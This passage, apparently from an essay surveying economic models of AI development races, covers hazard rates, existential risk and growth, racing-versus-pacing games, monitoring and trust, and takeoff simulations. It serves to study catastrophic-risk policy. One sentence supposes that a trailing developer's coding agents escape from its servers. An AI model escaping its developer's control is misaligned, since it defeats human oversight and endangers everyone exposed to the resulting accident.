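Constant rates imply that a race makes no progress. If A, B and C are still racing after a year, the formula gives another 13.3 months and another 20 percent risk, just as on the first day. Doraszelski objects that this makes everything a firm has learned irrelevant to its chances. In his model, a firm's finishing rate is

λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated from past effort, and the other symbols are constants that determine how much each counts. Setting γ to zero brings back the constant-rate models.

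A crude way to illustrate his point is to add a year at the start in which nobody knows enough to finish, but accidents already occur at the usual rate of 1.5 percent a month. After that year the original rates apply. The risk measured from the first day rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, but for a race that survives the first year, the remaining risk is again 20 percent. The constant-rate formula gives the wrong first-day risk with either finishing rate. Using the later rate of 2 percent per developer gives 20 percent, which is too low, and using the first year's rate of zero gives 100 percent, which is too high.

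The proportionality rule still holds after this change. If the developers do everything twice as fast, the preparatory year takes six months. If accident rates also double, the risk stays at 33 percent, because each stage has the same total hazard in half the time. If accident rates stay the same, the risk falls to 19 percent. The rule requires accident and finishing rates to change by the same factor at every stage, which is a strong condition if hazard changes along the technology path, but neither rate has to be constant.

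Accumulated knowledge also affects who stays in the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an early paper that Fudenberg co-wrote, measures a firm's experience by the total time it has spent on research. In its model, if both firms would lose money by racing all the way to a discovery, any head start, however small, keeps the follower out. Doraszelski finds instead that the follower eventually works harder than the leader, and he cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up.

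If every contestant adds hazard, this disagreement matters for safety as well as economics. If the slow D gives up, the risk falls back from 23.5 to 20 percent. If D tries to catch up, the effect on risk depends on how it does so. Better research would raise its finishing rate and reduce accidents per finish, but a rushed programme might raise its accident rate faster than its finishing rate.

### Accidents with a common cause

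The formula adds accident rates as if A's and B's accidents were independent. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) instead assume that if one firm's AI is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too. Their reason is that companies build AI systems with increasingly similar methods, and many systems derive from a few underlying models that may pass on the same flaws.

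In the example, suppose each developer's technology is equally likely to be sound, with no accidents, or flawed, with an accident rate of 1 percent a month, so that the average rate is still 0.5 percent. The risk of catastrophe is 18.9 percent if the developers' technologies are sound or flawed independently of one another, and 16.7 percent if all three share the same technology. Correlation lowers the risk slightly because it concentrates accidents in the same scenarios, where a second catastrophe would add no further harm.

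When systems can share flaws, a year in which nothing goes wrong is also evidence that the shared technology is sound, and the remaining risk falls from 16.7 to 13.7 percent. The hazard people should expect therefore declines with time, even though no system has become safer.

Choi and colleagues also examine how firms respond to correlation. In their two-period model, a firm can deploy early or spend the first period on testing, and early deployment reveals whether its technology is safe. Higher correlation makes a race to the bottom more likely because it raises the chance that both technologies are safe, which is when a head start is valuable. But it can also make firms wait and learn from a rival's deployment. This second effect depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and carry on. The race-length formula instead assumes that one firm's mistake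 ends the race for everyone, which leaves rivals no chance to learn from it.

### What ends the race

In *To regulate or not*, a disaster harms only the participant who skipped the safety procedures, and the others continue the race. If accidents in the three-developer example worked this way, the chance of at least one before the first finish would still be 20 percent. The chance that they eliminated all three developers before any of them finished would be only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, so extra contestants would make it more likely that someone finished.

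A longer race in that model is also no more dangerous if contestants take the same care, even though every contestant can have a disaster. Each contestant's risk depends on the share of steps it takes unsafely, so one that follows the safety procedures half the time runs half the risk of one that never does, whether the race has ten steps or a thousand.

Gan's every-contestant model is the closest of these to the formula, but the two differ on the effect of extra contestants. When each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own, total risk rises with the number of labs in Gan's calibrated cases, whereas an identical newcomer leaves M/(M + L) unchanged. In the formula, the first developer to finish stops the danger from all the others, so a newcomer shortens everyone's exposure enough to offset the hazard it adds. In Gan's model, each lab continues to its own arrival date, so a newcomer adds its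 hazard without reducing anyone else's. If A, B and C each continued until their own finish, their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which leaves a risk of 49 percent. A fourth identical developer would raise that risk to 59 percent.

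## Theory: when faster progress lowers total risk

Under the formula M/(M + L), a faster race is safer whenever accident rates rise less than in proportion to speed. The same result applies to a single civilisation with no competitors, choosing how fast to develop technologies that could destroy it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study this case without assuming constant rates or a finish line. They consider technology as a whole, from nuclear weapons to AI, and ask how likely it is that an existential catastrophe ever happens, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

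### Adding up hazard by level of technology

Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the hazard rate per year at that level, and v(A) the speed at which the civilisation passes through it. Crossing a short stretch dA takes dA/v years, and each of those years adds h to the cumulative hazard. Adding up over every level from today's level A₀ upward gives

H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

This is the same H as before, added up by level instead of by month. Speed appears only in the denominator, so doubling the speed over any stretch halves what that stretch adds to H, no matter how dangerous the stretch is. If a civilisation needs 50 years to cross a stretch with a hazard of 1 percent a year, H is 0.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 39 percent. At twice the speed, H is 0.25 and the probability is 22 percent.

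People who live through such an acceleration may well think it a mistake, because if each new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, going faster raises the hazard rate at once and the benefit comes later. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. The chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. But on the same assumptions, it also raises the probability of a catastrophe in the first 15 years after the leap from 1.7 percent to 2.1 percent.

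Whether to support the leap therefore depends heavily on the time horizon. Someone who cares only about the next 15 years should oppose it even if the theory is right. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft asked why the draft's graphs span hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover 20 to 100.

The time saved must also not be lost later at a more dangerous level. Suppose a civilisation saves ten years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then spends ten extra years at a level with a hazard of 1 percent a year. It avoids 0.01 of cumulative hazard but adds 0.1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't cover this case, because it requires faster movement through some levels with no slowdown at the others.

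### Why later technology has to be safe

The models in earlier sections count hazard only until the race ends, but here there is no end point, so the cumulative hazard H can be infinite. If the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is at most 37 percent and the chance of surviving 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, and passing through a few levels more quickly doesn't prevent it.

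Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard H finite. Suppose the hazard at level A is 1/A, and A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, where t is the number of years from now. The hazard falls forever, but so slowly that H is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. A permanent acceleration can therefore make long-run survival possible when it otherwise would not be.

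Permanent stagnation instead fixes the hazard at its present level, and any positive level eventually produces a catastrophe if it persists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and with enough repetitions it would presumably not survive.

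Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speed can't make catastrophe more likely if it is already certain, and makes it less likely if it is avoidable. But even when catastrophe is certain, speed can do harm by bringing it sooner, and they acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy in this way. For example, a civilisation that stays at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year lasts 1,000 years on average. If it accelerates to a state where the hazard is 1 percent a year forever, it lasts about 100.

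### Step hazard and the safest speed

The danger considered so far comes from having technology. Step hazard comes from developing it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner model its rate as proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and the exponent ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. Dividing by v, as in the integral, gives a hazard per unit of progress proportional to v^(ζ − 1).

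When ζ = 1, speed does not affect total risk, as in Gan's step hazard. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in a 2016 model of "Russian roulette", in which each new technology carries a fixed risk. A civilisation can then improve its chances of survival only by skipping some experiments. Jones finds that it should eventually stop experimenting if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows.

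If ζ is greater than 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen together than in sequence, so faster progress raises total risk. Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is less than 1.

When a civilisation faces both kinds of hazard and ζ is above 1, the safest speed is an intermediate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state hazard is 0.4 percent a year and step hazard is 0.1 percent a year times the square of the speed. The table shows the cumulative hazard of making the progress that would take 50 years at speed 1.

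| Speed | Years taken | H from state hazard | H from step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 35% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 8 | 6.25 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 35% |

If s is the state hazard per year and c is the step hazard at speed 1, then H at speed v is proportional to s/v + cv. This is lowest at v = √(s/c), which is 2 here. With a state hazard of 0.1 percent, the safest speed would be 1, and with 0.025 percent it would be 0.5. The safest speed is zero only if existing technology is perfectly safe. Adding steps whose risk doesn't depend on speed raises H by the same amount in every row, so the safest speed doesn't change.

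This result is central to the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. They write that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and conclude that a society growing more slowly than this doesn't have to choose between prosperity and survival. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business website, this rate may have an upper limit but is never zero while existing technology carries any danger.

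The essay goes much further and advises against braking at all, which doesn't follow. In the table, a civilisation at speed 4 reduces its risk from 22 to 18 percent by slowing to 2, while one at speed 1 gets the same benefit by speeding up. We would need estimates of state hazard and ζ to know which one we resemble. A positive safest speed also rules out only permanent stagnation, and most proposed pauses are temporary.

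### Richer societies and safer policy

The integral gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for one in economics. Their model has a planner who can give up some consumption to lower the hazard, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps, then

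consumption = Ax

hazard rate = cA^α x^β

where c is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how much the hazard responds to technology and to safety policy. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society halves x, consumption stays the same but the hazard falls by half, because 2 × ¼ = ½. Society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, as long as β is greater than α.

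In the model, a poor society spends nothing on safety because extra consumption is worth too much to it, so the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Eventually they start giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard peaks and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Long-run survival requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to fall by more than half whenever consumption doubles, which is in line with the macroeconomic estimates they cite.

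With this kind of policy, faster growth lowers total risk by more than the integral alone implies, because it brings forward the years when society is willing to pay for safety, and because expecting a better future makes people more careful today.

Policy can also offset step hazard. Once society has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), the threshold is 5, compared with 1 without policy. The higher threshold relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures like protective equipment, which has to be bought again for each laboratory. The threshold also stays at 1 until society starts spending on safety, which happens after about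 25 years in the main simulation.

### Objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that the future will be safe enough. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end within a few centuries if we survive it. They think risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

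Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly agree. They write that without policy, anyone who wants to speed up technology for the sake of safety is relying on "blind hope". Their answer is the Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers an earlier version of it among the best arguments for a time of perils, though he has several objections to it.

The earlier model, from a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner alone, treats consumption as the source of danger. That suits climate change better than engineered pandemics or AI, where the danger comes from the technology. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this model withstands Thorstad's criticism, and they seem to be right on this point.

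Thorstad also argues that spending more can't always make humanity safer. Full protection from asteroids would require technology to deflect them, but the same technology could steer one towards Earth, so some leading experts on existential risk oppose developing it. The 2024 model doesn't resolve this objection, because giving up consumption always reduces the hazard in the model, and the condition that β exceeds α guarantees that a richer society can afford to be safer. Even Aschenbrenner, in the 2020 draft, conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns.

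His remaining worry is that real governments don't choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather others paid for it, and short election cycles favour quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, since the curve appears at any discount rate. They accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, but only if the failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh it. Their model leaves out an obvious candidate for such a failure, a race between rivals who each bear only part of the damage.

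The most important limit for AI is that the result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down science as a whole. An AI race accelerates one technology and may leave the institutions and safety methods needed for it unchanged. If so, the civilisation is on a different path rather than moving faster along the same one, and we can't tell from the integral whether the new path is safer.

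Thorstad doesn't assess the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting one capable actor in charge of managing every other risk. Many people who want to reach advanced AI quickly for safety's sake rely on some version of that argument.

### When safety improves with the calendar

The integral assumes that a given level of technology is equally dangerous whenever a civilisation reaches it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which this is false. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so a higher k means faster progress. The hazard is proportional to technology, but safety measures divide it by (1 + t)², and faster technology doesn't bring those measures any sooner. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k − 2), and adding it up over all future years gives

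H = 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1, and infinity otherwise

At k = 0, the cumulative hazard H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. At k = 0.5, H rises to 2 and the chance of survival falls to 13.5 percent. At k = 1.5, H is infinite and survival is impossible. Stagnation, the worst choice in the original model, is now better than any growth.

The slow civilisation (k = 0.5) reaches ten times its starting technology level after 99 years, when the hazard rate is 0.001 a year. The fast one (k = 1.5) reaches it in less than four years, when the hazard rate is 0.46 a year. The fast civilisation passes through that level about 65 times as quickly, but its hazard rate there is 464 times as high, so it accumulates about seven times as much hazard at that level.

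Over a limited stretch of progress, going faster can also raise total risk at some speeds and lower it at others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology's hazard starts at 1 percent a year and that progress alone multiplies it by 100 by the end of development, growing it by the same factor with each equal step. Safety research halves the hazard every calendar year, and the danger ends when development does.

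| Time to finish | H | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 year | 0.13 | 12% |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 14% |
| 4 years | 0.11 | 11% |
| 8 years | 0.05 | 5% |

Slowing the race from six months to two years increases the risk, because the extra exposure outweighs what researchers learn. Slowing it from two years to eight reduces the risk by almost two thirds. In this example, advocates of speed and advocates of delay could both be right, and a modest delay could be worse than either a fast race or a long delay. The fast race looks good only because the example assumes that the danger stops at the finish and that there is no step hazard or launch risk.

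If most of the danger is in a single launch, the choice of speed becomes a choice of date. Gan credits a simple rule for this choice to Binder (2021), and Bostrom uses a similar condition in his 2026 paper on timing. Let b be the background hazard rate while the civilisation waits, and p(t) the probability that a launch at time t goes well. Then

probability of surviving until the launch and through it = e^(−bt) × p(t)

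Waiting a little longer raises this probability if p's proportional growth rate is higher than b, and lowers it if the rate is lower than b. If b is 0.1 percent a year, for example, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1 percent of its current value.

When the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r and the background hazard is b, the rule is to launch once the launch risk is down to b/(b + r). If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the civilisation should wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is about 1 percent. Waiting raises its overall chance of survival from 80 to 96 percent.

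If the background hazard is instead 1.5 percent a month, the total accident rate of the three developers in the last section, the threshold becomes 64 percent and the civilisation should launch at once. If safety research halved the launch risk every six months, the threshold would be about 11 percent and the civilisation should wait nearly five months. Whether to wait therefore depends on the danger from existing systems and on how quickly safety research reduces the launch risk. Because the rule accounts only for the next small step, following it can also mean launching just before a breakthrough that would have justified a longer wait.

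How much safety work depends on calendar time is an open question. Laws, international agreements and years of experience with deployed systems are hard to speed up. Technical research may be easier to speed up, because better AI can help with it. Gan cites Dario Amodei's argument that current AI has greatly raised the productivity of safety research. To the extent that this is true, slowing AI also slows part of the safety work, and the original integral becomes a better guide. But nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, with or without AI's help.

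## Theory: games in which rivals share one hazard

A single civilisation can choose its own speed or launch date, but the length of a race depends on all the rivals. In the next group of models, each rival decides when to stop or slow down, knowing that one disaster would ruin everyone. The length of the race follows from these decisions, so we can use the models to study what would make it longer or shorter.

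### When two rivals stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, each of which earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The hazard depends only on the leader, and the danger ends once both firms stop. A firm that stops can't restart.

Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped. If the firm continues for another month, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all, with a probability equal to that month's hazard. It should continue while the percentage gain exceeds the hazard and stop when the two are equal. The interest rate doesn't affect this decision because the firm earns its current profit during that month either way.

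Suppose a month of progress at first raises a firm's own profit by 6 percent, and that this gain halves every year. Equal progress by a rival cancels half of the gain. The hazard is 1.5 percent a month. After two years the gain from a firm's own progress has fallen to 1.5 percent, which matches the hazard, so the firms race for 24 months. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.36, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent.

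If the firms could sign a binding agreement, they would also account for the profit each takes from the other. A month of joint progress raises each firm's profit by only 3 percent at the start and 1.5 percent after one year. They would agree to stop at 12 months, when the cumulative hazard H is 0.18 and the risk is 16 percent.

The table shows why they don't do this without an agreement. It gives a firm's final profit multiplied by the probability that no disaster happens first, with its profit at the start of the race set to 1.

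| | Rival stops at month 12 | Rival stops at month 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm stops at month 12 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Firm stops at month 24 | 1.17 | 1.03 |

Each firm does better by continuing to month 24, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both stopped at month 12. A firm that stops alone at month 12 doesn't make the world safer, because its rival still takes the frontier to month 24.

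After month 24, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too, so their conflict becomes a coordination problem. Coordination is easy if they can see each other's decisions immediately, because once one firm stops, the other has no reason to go on alone.

A higher hazard makes the race shorter but not necessarily safer. If we double the hazard to 3 percent a month, the firms stop after 12 months instead of 24, and the total risk is still 30 percent. The total risk is highest, at 32 percent, when the hazard is about 2.2 percent a month. When the hazard is 6 percent a month or more, the total risk is zero because the firms never start.

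Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that a worse catastrophe makes rivals deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. Each of Tan's rivals expects the other to deploy regardless, and Tan therefore predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's firms each expect that if they stop, the rival will see this and stop too, which removes the danger. In that model, a warning that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard would make them stop earlier.

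### How far the frontier can go

The 24-month answer is exact because I assumed a rival's technology doesn't affect the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. Fudenberg and Koh also allow this gain to be larger when the rival is more advanced, but then they can prove only that the frontier ends up between two limits.

The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop if it always believed that its rival was about to stop advancing. This belief is too optimistic while both are racing, so the firm overestimates its profit from continuing. If a firm would stop even with this belief, neither firm has a reason to continue. The lower limit is the level at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never started.

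The limits can be far apart. In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard grows as technology advances. If each firm always gets half the market, both limits are 1.0 units of time, which implies a 22 percent risk of disaster. If a technological lead wins market share, the limits at a moderate setting are 1.9 and 3.5 units, with risks of 44 and 78 percent. The hazard at each level of technology is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from competition for market share.

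In any equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times below it. They can't both plan to stop at the same earlier date, because each would gain by letting the other stop and then continuing alone for a while.

### Slow monitoring

In practice, a firm may take months to find out that its rival has stopped. Until then, it keeps advancing and taking business from the rival, and the hazard continues. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first, and both may keep racing past the upper limit while they wait.

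Fudenberg and Koh show that if news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. In the two-year illustration, a six-month overshoot would raise the risk from 30 to 36 percent.

If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. If a unit of time in the numerical example is read as a year, a continuing race would produce a disaster after one year on average, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay exceeds 15 years. Even then, there are also equilibria in which the firms stop. Slow monitoring therefore seems unlikely to produce an endless race by itself, at least between firms that trust each other to respond.

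### Low trust

Trust here means a firm's belief that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions, rather than one that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. The table gives the boundaries between them in their example when detection takes two years on average. The patient firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, as in the paper. I applied the same formulas to impatient firms, which discount at 30 percent.

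| Chance that the rival is rational, patient firms | Same, impatient firms | What can happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Below 19% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9–17% | 19–47% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Above 47% | The chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises |

In the first row, disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational and would have stopped together, because each thinks the other is too likely to continue. In the last row, patient firms that give each other a 50 percent chance of being rational have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

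Patient firms need little trust because they have much to gain from a safe future, while impatient firms need considerably more. The trust thresholds are therefore only as informative as the profits and discount rates used to calculate them, and nobody has estimated those for AI companies facing a catastrophe.

Faster monitoring can also make it harder for firms to stop. Firms can stop together on an agreed date or one after the other. Fast detection helps when they stop in turn, because the firm that stops first soon gets a response. But it undermines stopping together, because a firm may wait past the agreed date to check that its rival has really stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

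In the example with patient firms and a trust level of about 8 percent, stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium if detection takes more than about 28 months. Going first becomes worthwhile if detection takes less than about seven months. If detection takes between about seven and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. This happens only in a narrow range of low trust, but it means a modest improvement in monitoring may not help.

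### When existing systems remain dangerous

All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider what happens if it doesn't. A firm that stops then avoids only the extra hazard that further progress would have added. It stops when

proportional profit gain = λ′/(r + λ)

where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast it rises as technology advances, and r is the discount rate.

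If the hazard in the two-year illustration stays at 1.5 percent a month whether or not the firms stop, λ′ is zero and they never stop. Even a very high hazard doesn't lead them to stop unless it is rising.

A higher hazard can now make the race longer. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.78 percent a month and rises by 0.03 percentage points with each month of progress, and the firms discount profits at 0.5 percent a month. They stop after 24 months, when the hazard has reached 1.5 percent. If we add two percentage points to the hazard at every level of technology, they race for nearly 38 months. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms that will probably be destroyed anyway have less to protect.

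An agreed stop is also worth less. In the original illustration, stopping at month 12 kept the total risk at 16 percent forever. If the systems built by then continue to produce a hazard of 1.5 percent a month, the risk reaches 30 percent by month 24, the same as if the firms had kept racing. Stopping helps in this case only if something makes the existing systems safer.

### Racing or pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises, so it can catch up with existing systems during a pause and bring the hazard to zero. Firms can now change speed at any time and can resume after a pause.

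Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to wait. If the two are level but above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up, unless they are too far ahead of it.

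Let α be the proportional gain in a firm's profit from one unit of its own progress, β the proportional loss from one unit of its rival's progress, and g the speed at which the safety threshold advances, as a fraction of full speed. Suppose, for example, that a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1 percent, and that the safety threshold advances at half speed. The hazard above the threshold is constant.

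| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5% a month | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5–1% a month | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1% a month | Pacing |

Two firms that race for a month instead of pacing gain an extra half-month of progress, which raises each one's profit by 0.5 percent. If the hazard is below 0.5 percent, both prefer the race. The upper cutoff applies to a firm that leads a rival that always races. By pacing for a month, the leader gives up half a month of progress, worth 1 percent of its profit. If the hazard is above 1 percent, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even though its rival won't, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

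In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once either of them races. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer race. At a hazard of 0.4 percent a month, the firms race forever and a disaster is eventually certain. At 1.2 percent a month, three times the hazard, firms that start on the threshold can move along it and face no risk. Firms have a commercial reason to avoid the danger only when it is large enough to affect their profits.

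Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If the threshold advances at three-quarters of full speed, both cutoffs halve, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4 percent. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, more patient firms are easier to slow down, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

Whether the firms pause also depends on where they start. With the hazard at 1.2 percent a month and profits discounted at 1.5 percent a month, two firms that are level but already above the threshold will pause together only if safety can catch up within about 39 months. A pause of that length carries a 38 percent risk of disaster by itself, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it would carry none. If the firms are further above the threshold, they keep racing, even though that makes disaster certain in the end.

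I think the weakest assumption here is that the hazard is exactly zero at the threshold. With even a small constant hazard below it, firms that paced forever would also eventually face disaster. The threshold also rises at a fixed speed, so firms can't speed it up by doing more safety research or slow it down by doing less.

### Hidden capabilities

A company may have a much stronger model in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new model produces profit, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only after a fixed delay. A firm can then break a pacing agreement in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The rival never catches up, even if it starts racing as soon as it finds out, because both firms are then moving at full speed.

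The longest delay that pacing can survive depends strongly on the hazard. With the numbers from the last example, it is about 10 months at a hazard of 0.55 percent a month, 21 months at 0.6 percent and 82 months at 0.8 percent. If companies kept their models hidden for a year, pacing would survive at 0.6 percent but fail at 0.55 percent. Pacing survives any delay at 1 percent or more, and below 0.5 percent it fails however short the delay is.

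Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies say that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and this kind of openness would help with that. But openness can't make pacing work when the hazard is too low for the firms to care about.

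Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities can make close rivals more reckless. In their model, each state chooses a safety level only once, so neither can use the information to punish a rival that breaks an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness is useful mainly because it makes such punishment possible.

### Short races, long races and unsafe behaviour

The time left until the finish can also affect how carefully developers work. *To regulate or not* studies this with an evolutionary model in which players copy the behaviour of those who earn more. A hundred simulated developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

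Developers earn income each round, and the winner of the last round gets a very large prize. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the two developers share an income of 4 per round. Taking safety precautions costs a developer 1 per round. Skipping them makes it 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that destroys its earnings.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the income. Two unsafe developers split the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but may lose it. Safety therefore gives higher average earnings if the disaster probability is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But a safe developer always loses the prize to an unsafe one, so safe behaviour spreads only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers become unsafe even though they would all earn more by being safe. With five developers in each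 race, the upper boundary rises to 94 percent.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about their regular income. Safe behaviour can then compete with unsafe behaviour at disaster probabilities above 25 percent, even without monitoring. This is mainly because some developers copy their opponents, so a developer that skips safety loses its advantage once its rival does the same.

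Monitoring also works better in long races. If inspectors catch unsafe developers in half of all rounds, the 25 percent threshold falls to 17 percent. In a short race, inspections make almost no difference, because a developer that loses one round's income can still win the prize.

A longer race is therefore safer in this model because developers behave more safely. However, the risk falls only on the unsafe developer, which gives it more reason to be careful than if everyone shared the damage. When a disaster also destroys the opponent's earnings, the short-race results hardly change, because a safe developer that is losing the race has little to lose. In the long race, the threshold for safe behaviour rises from 25 to 50 percent, because safety is worth less to a developer if its rival's carelessness can ruin it anyway.

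The policy advice also depends on ignoring harm to the public. In long races with a low probability of disaster, the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking because developers would earn more on average. This may be reasonable when the disaster is a failed product, but it doesn't carry over to a catastrophe that harms people outside the race.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) change who competes with whom. When a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common in both short and long races. A regular grid in which everyone has four neighbours makes almost no difference. The first result may be relevant to the thousands of companies that build AI products. The original model probably better describes the handful of companies at the frontier, because they all compete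 with one another.

### When trailing developers also cause accidents

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, only the leader affects the hazard, so a follower cannot cause a disaster while it catches up. Under the pacing profile, the follower develops at full speed while the leader waits. But if C is the follower and its own coding agents can escape from its servers, the leader's restraint gives C time to have that accident.

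Leaving out the follower's accidents also makes the race too easy to end. If each firm in the two-year illustration creates its own hazard of 0.75 percent a month while it develops, the total is still 1.5 percent when both are racing. But a firm that stops removes only its own half, and the other half continues until its rival stops too. Each firm therefore goes on until its gain falls to 0.75 percent, which takes 36 months instead of 24. The total risk rises from 30 to 42 percent, although the best agreement would still be to stop at 12 months. With three firms that each add 0.5 percent, the race lasts 43 months and the risk is 48 percent.

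Gan's model centres on the problem that each lab counts only its share of the hazard it adds. Fudenberg and Koh recognise a related problem. They suggest that if a close follower matters almost as much as the leader, a firm that stops makes the race less dangerous for the remaining firms and may encourage them to continue for longer.

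## Calibrated simulations of a race with shared hazard

Whether delay makes a race safer depends on how dangerous existing systems are and how quickly research makes later ones safer. Gan quantifies both in three papers from October and November 2026.

### The takeoff model

Gan models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Each lab's computing power (compute) doubles every six months, and the lab divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

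Better AI models also do research faster, so the speed of progress is

v = φ(F) × √(xK)

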